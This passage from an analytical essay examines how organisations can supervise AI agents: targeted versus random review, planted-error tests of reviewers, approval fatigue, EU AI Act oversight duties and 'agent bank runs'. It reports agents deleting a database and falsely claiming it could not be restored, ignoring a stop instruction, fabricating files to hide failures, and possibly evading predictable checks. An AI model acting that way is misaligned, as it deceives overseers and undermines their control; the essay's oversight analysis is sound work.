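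Even then, a grader sees only what happened before the session ended. The agent's transcript doesn't include the customer whose file went to the wrong person or the stranger who lost a place at the gym. Companies could contact a random sample of users a month later to ask whether anyone had found or repaired damage from the session. They could also give outsiders an easy way to report harm from an agent, as long as the agent identified itself when it acted.

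Some of the necessary figures may already exist. The software company Gusto told Anthropic that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May had included at least one action that auto mode refused. This rate has a clear denominator, but it combines dangerous actions with harmless ones refused by mistake. If companies published such figures by type of action, along with the share of refusals that were correct and the number of harmful actions the check failed to refuse, outsiders could estimate how often agents attempt something serious and how often they succeed.

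## Using the evidence to decide where people should supervise agents

People can't check everything that agents do, so organisations have to choose which actions people check. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, Anthropic employees' agents were running for six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their work week to read everything their agents produced, and longer to check whether it was right.

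The six-to-one ratio measures how much agent activity there is to supervise, not how much useful work agents do. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, a Spanish-language news article, explains that the researchers assumed a 40-hour week for people and added up the running time of every agent and subagent, leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes. Anthropic is also an extreme case because it makes the agents its staff use. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports a ratio of 19 to one in Anthropic's research departments. At that ratio, an employee who spent half of every workday watching one agent at a time would see less than 3% of the agents' running time.

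Agents also spend a lot of time waiting for people. BusinessToday's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* puts the wait for human input at around 80% of session time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, instead attributes around 80% of delays to that wait, which is a weaker claim, but Diario TI supports the session-time figure. An idle agent costs little, so the waiting may not matter much in itself, but it gives a busy employee a reason to approve requests quickly.

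### Where one reviewer should look

In the earlier invented example, a company's agents carry out a million email actions and a thousand production actions a month. The expected loss is $5,000 from the email actions and $1 million from the production actions. Suppose the company has one reviewer, who can check 1,000 actions a month before they run.

If the reviewer picks actions at random, about 999 of those checked each month will be emails and one will be a production action. Since 1% of production actions go wrong, the reviewer would see a production error about once every eight years. By checking only production actions, the reviewer could cover all 1,000 in a month, including the ten expected to go wrong.

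The loss prevented also depends on how many errors the reviewer catches:

| Share of errors caught | Loss prevented per month, random checks | Loss prevented per month, production actions only |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,004 | $1,000,000 |
| 60% | $602 | $600,000 |
| 13.6% | $137 | $136,000 |

The lower two rates are close to those in Yan's simulated day and Anthropic's experiment with planted commands. Targeting makes the reviewer about 1,000 times as useful at any catch rate. But a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors still misses eight or nine of the ten, so the company expects to lose $864,000 a month.

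Checking fewer actions more carefully may be better. At two minutes each, 1,000 checks take about 33 hours. In the same time, the reviewer could spend ten minutes on each of 200 production actions. If the extra time raised the catch rate to 80%, reviewing 200 randomly selected actions would prevent $160,000 in losses, slightly more than rushing through all 1,000. The reviewer could prevent more by choosing the 200 actions with the most at stake, such as deletions without a backup. If those actions accounted for 80% of the expected loss, careful review would prevent $640,000.

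Before hiring a reviewer, the company should ask whether the agent needs all the access it has. After Lemkin's agent deleted his database, Replit separated development databases from live ones. A restriction like that works even when nobody is paying attention, and it leaves the reviewer with fewer dangerous actions to check.

### Why some checks should stay random

Targeting works only for dangers that someone has already identified. Suppose that in 1,000 of the million "email" actions, a supplier has sent new bank details, and the agent both replies and updates the payment system. A reviewer who checks only production actions will miss all of these updates.

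With a hundred random checks a month, the company would have about a 10% chance of checking at least one such update in a given month, and about a 70% chance over a year. The reviewer would still have to recognise the danger, but once they did, the company could move all the updates into the group that gets close review.

The random checks replace 100 checks of production actions. If the reviewer drops the 100 least risky ones, and these account for 1% of the expected loss, the change costs at most $10,000 a month. If the bank updates go wrong as often as production actions, and each failure costs as much, they add $1 million a month to the expected loss. The random checks would be worth their cost even if they took a year to find these updates. The reviewer can also do random checks after the action, when there is more time, because their main purpose is to find out what agents are doing.

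Predictable checks are also easier to evade. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that an agent that can predict what its overseer won't inspect could hide bad behaviour. They cite research in which agents hid failures by making up files or substituting other sources when the right ones were unavailable. An attacker who knows that the company reviews only database commands could also avoid review by working through email.

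Random checks will usually miss a very rare event, such as a break-in that takes only a few dozen actions. Software that scans every action has a better chance of finding it.

### What usage data can contribute

Companies that count agents' actions can at least tell when their reviewers no longer have enough time. Financial Express reports that code commits (saved changes to a program) per engineer at Anthropic rose about 5.1-fold between December 2025 and May 2026. If production actions in the example grew as fast and the reviewer still checked 1,000 a month, the share under review would fall from 100% to about 20% in five months, without anyone deciding to supervise agents less.

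Counts can also show that agents have started doing a new kind of work. A company that sees the first payments in its agents' logs should decide who approves them, even if there are only three. Public data can lead a company to consider this earlier, as when Stein found over a thousand servers with payment tools. Published averages are less useful for spotting new kinds of work, because a new and dangerous use may involve too few customers to noticeably change an average.

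Approval records may show where people have stopped checking what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviewers whose decisions get faster while their approval rate stays the same, or who spend no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are ambiguous, because people also get faster at a job they know well and have fewer reasons to object if the agent improves.

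Planting errors is a more direct way to test reviewers. If a company adds 50 fake errors to a reviewer's queue and the reviewer catches 30, the true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 46% and 72%. The fakes may also help people stay alert, because bad requests would make up about 6% of the queue instead of 1%. But if the fakes are easier to spot than real mistakes, the test will overstate how many real mistakes the reviewer catches.

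Both methods involve monitoring employees, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that managers could use the data to judge people's performance. If reviewers know the company tracks how long they spend, they may simply wait before clicking.

Where people should supervise agents also depends on how much harm an error would do. The people who run the company's systems can best estimate this, because they know which databases have backups and which customers would suffer if a record went missing.

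### Should rules require approval of every action?

Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action an agent takes, which it expects would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. It thinks regulators should focus instead on whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively. To support this, it recommends that product developers give users trustworthy information about what an agent is doing and simple ways to redirect it.

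The low catch rates in experiments strengthen this argument. If people refuse only about one dangerous command in seven, a law that gives them more commands to approve will achieve little and may tire them further. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, because it sells agents and fewer mandatory prompts would make them more convenient to use. But Mitchell and colleagues, who don't work for an AI developer's product team, also treat approval fatigue as a serious problem.

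The standard Anthropic prefers is harder to enforce. An inspector can confirm in a few minutes that a product has an approval step, but may need an experiment to find out whether its users can really intervene. Intervening also takes time. Summer Yue was watching her agent when it began deleting her email, and she still had to run to her computer to stop it. If the agent had sent one confidential file to the wrong person, it would have finished before she could react.

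Anthropic objects to requiring approval for every action, but this objection is much weaker if only a few actions require it. About 0.8% of the tool calls in its API sample appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, if only irreversible actions required approval, an agent that made 1,000 calls would need it about eight times. People might read eight requests carefully, though the same experiments give some reason to doubt it.

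Many governments and developers favour this middle course, in which the risk and reversibility of an action determine when a person has to decide. IMDA's framework, for example, recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and actions beyond a limit the user has set. Checking unusual behaviour is valuable because it could catch dangers that nobody had listed in advance.

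Approval is only one option at such points. Operator, OpenAI's early browser agent, asked for confirmation before taking actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. IBM researchers have proposed a "containment ladder" for agents that start to misbehave. Software would first slow the agent's tool calls, then cut off its access to sensitive resources, and shut it down only in critical cases.

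These controls need to work without the agent's cooperation. IMDA recommends running stop switches in a separate part of the system that the agent can't change. Yue told her agent to stop, but it processed the instruction as just another message and carried on.

Some supporters of this approach would also relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This saves people's attention, but a good record doesn't rule out rare failures as well as it seems to. After 1,000 production actions without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by the rule of three. At $100,000 per failure, the expected loss over the next 1,000 actions could be as high as $300,000. The record also comes from one version of the model with one set of tools, so it becomes much weaker evidence when either changes.

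It is also hard to judge in advance whether an action can be reversed. Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore his database, and an agent could also wrongly claim that a deletion is safe. Where possible, the rule should depend on facts that ordinary software can check, such as whether a backup exists and when someone last tested it.

### Can supervisors stay able to step in?

Both Anthropic's approach and the risk-based one rely on people being able to recognise problems. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents weakens that ability. They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is happening, so is least prepared when the machine fails.

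They think agents make this problem worse. The user has to pursue a goal while approving actions, following the plan and anticipating side effects. The agent produces reasoning, tool results and messages faster than anyone can read them. Over months, people who no longer do the work themselves may forget how to judge it, and beginners may never learn how.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Suppose a tired reviewer approves a plan because its summary sounds confident. If the developer treats approvals as a sign of success when training the next model, that model may learn to write more confident summaries. Reviewers would then approve its plans more readily and check them less closely. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't show that it has happened in a deployed agent.

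The evidence for lasting loss of skill is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Much of it comes from studies of chatbots, essay writing and older kinds of automation. In Anthropic's planted-command experiment, people approved most dangerous commands even early in the session. This result supports the claim that people supervise agents badly, but it doesn't show that supervising agents made them worse at it.

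One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to assess, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt. But better agents may also make fewer mistakes for people to catch.

Mitchell and colleagues consider clearer displays and explanations necessary but not a full solution, because people rarely study explanations in detail and a wrong explanation can mislead them. The study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues offers some support for this view, since a better display made people faster and more confident but hardly more accurate.

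A third objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once developers can train agents to reliably do what people want. Nobody has shown yet that developers can do this, and people's ratings are a poor guide for training if the raters prefer agreeable answers to correct ones. Even an agent trained to do what people want can misunderstand a vague request.

Mitchell and colleagues therefore want developers and employers to change the conditions in which people supervise. Their proposals include:

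- having people write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation;
- grouping related actions so that a reviewer can judge them together;
- moving reviewers between tasks, and giving them breaks;
- having people regularly do the work without AI;
- choosing reviewers who don't benefit when the agent's work goes through.

The first proposal seems promising for judgement calls, because most of the analysts in Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial adopted whichever method the agent favoured. It might not be enough, since many analysts who had already taken a side also switched. The last proposal is harder to carry out, because a programmer who uses an agent to meet a deadline both supervises it and benefits from approving its work quickly.

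These measures take time, and users may dislike them, but they could pay for themselves where errors are expensive. If breaks and rotation raised the catch rate in the production example from 13.6% to 30%, they would prevent another $164,000 in losses a month. A company could measure the effect by planting errors before and after the change.

In 2025 Mitchell and other colleagues took a firmer position. According to Anthropic's summary, they argued against developing fully autonomous agents at all, because risk increases with autonomy. The more an agent does alone, the fewer chances anyone has to stop a mistake, including one that nobody thought of when setting the agent's limits. The argument is most persuasive for agents that can cause severe and permanent harm, because a company can't undo that harm after learning from the failure.

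Some highly autonomous agents pose little risk, such as those in Anthropic's API data that only checked whether computer systems were running properly. A ban on full autonomy would stop these harmless uses, but it would still allow an agent to move money if a person clicked "approve" without reading the request. Limiting what an agent can do alone would address the danger more directly.

### Dangers that no single supervisor can see

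Some harms would get past even an attentive supervisor because each action looks reasonable by itself. Suppose a rumour spreads about a bank, and within an hour 10,000 customers' agents each propose moving $20,000 elsewhere. Each customer might check the transfer carefully and sensibly approve it, but together they would withdraw $200 million.

Stein calls this an "agent bank run" and argues that regulators should monitor the tools available to agents, as well as model outputs. The aim is for regulators to notice early that agents are gaining the ability to make payments, so they can ask the right companies for interviews or usage data. The method wouldn't detect a run in progress, because public tool registries don't record transfers. The UK's financial authorities took part in a trial of it.

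For finance, Stein suggests also tracking agents' share of all transactions, whether their activity concentrates in particular markets or times of day, and how closely their actions move together. Most of that data is available only to banks, payment companies and market operators. Stein also suggests that developers and regulators could require a person to authenticate the most consequential actions, such as large transfers.

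Tool monitoring takes few resources and doesn't depend on AI companies' permission, so it suits early, exploratory questions. It becomes less informative as agents rely more on general tools such as browsers. Stein suggests regulators could then monitor published skills, which are stored instructions for particular jobs. Stein also acknowledges that the method will stop being useful if agents build their own tools as needed.

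These structural risks are still mostly theoretical, as Stein says. The case for monitoring them now is that a regulator would need a year of background data in a crisis, and by then it would be too late to collect it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act is close to Anthropic's position on approvals, since it generally requires that people be able to intervene but not that they approve each action. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar control. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

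Organisations that deploy high-risk systems have duties too. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. Someone who is allowed to stop a recruitment system but would lose their job for doing so doesn't really have that authority.

The Act also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks contain little about whether people can realistically do all this at each decision point. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a company that wants to show its oversight is effective has to choose its own test. Planting errors and counting how many the overseers catch would be a reasonable test.

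The Act does regulate individual decisions in one area. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If their mistakes were unrelated, two reviewers who each catch 60% of wrong matches would together catch 84%, but a convincing lookalike might fool both.

The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Organisations should check which timetable now applies to their system.

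The oversight duties in Article 14 depend mainly on what people use a system for. They cover an agent that ranks job applicants, even while it is only moving a CV into a folder. An agent that maintains an online shop's customer database would usually fall outside them, even though it could delete every record. Other laws, such as those on data protection, may still apply. But a company that relied on Article 14 to decide where to put its reviewers could assign several people to the recruitment agent and none to the database agent.
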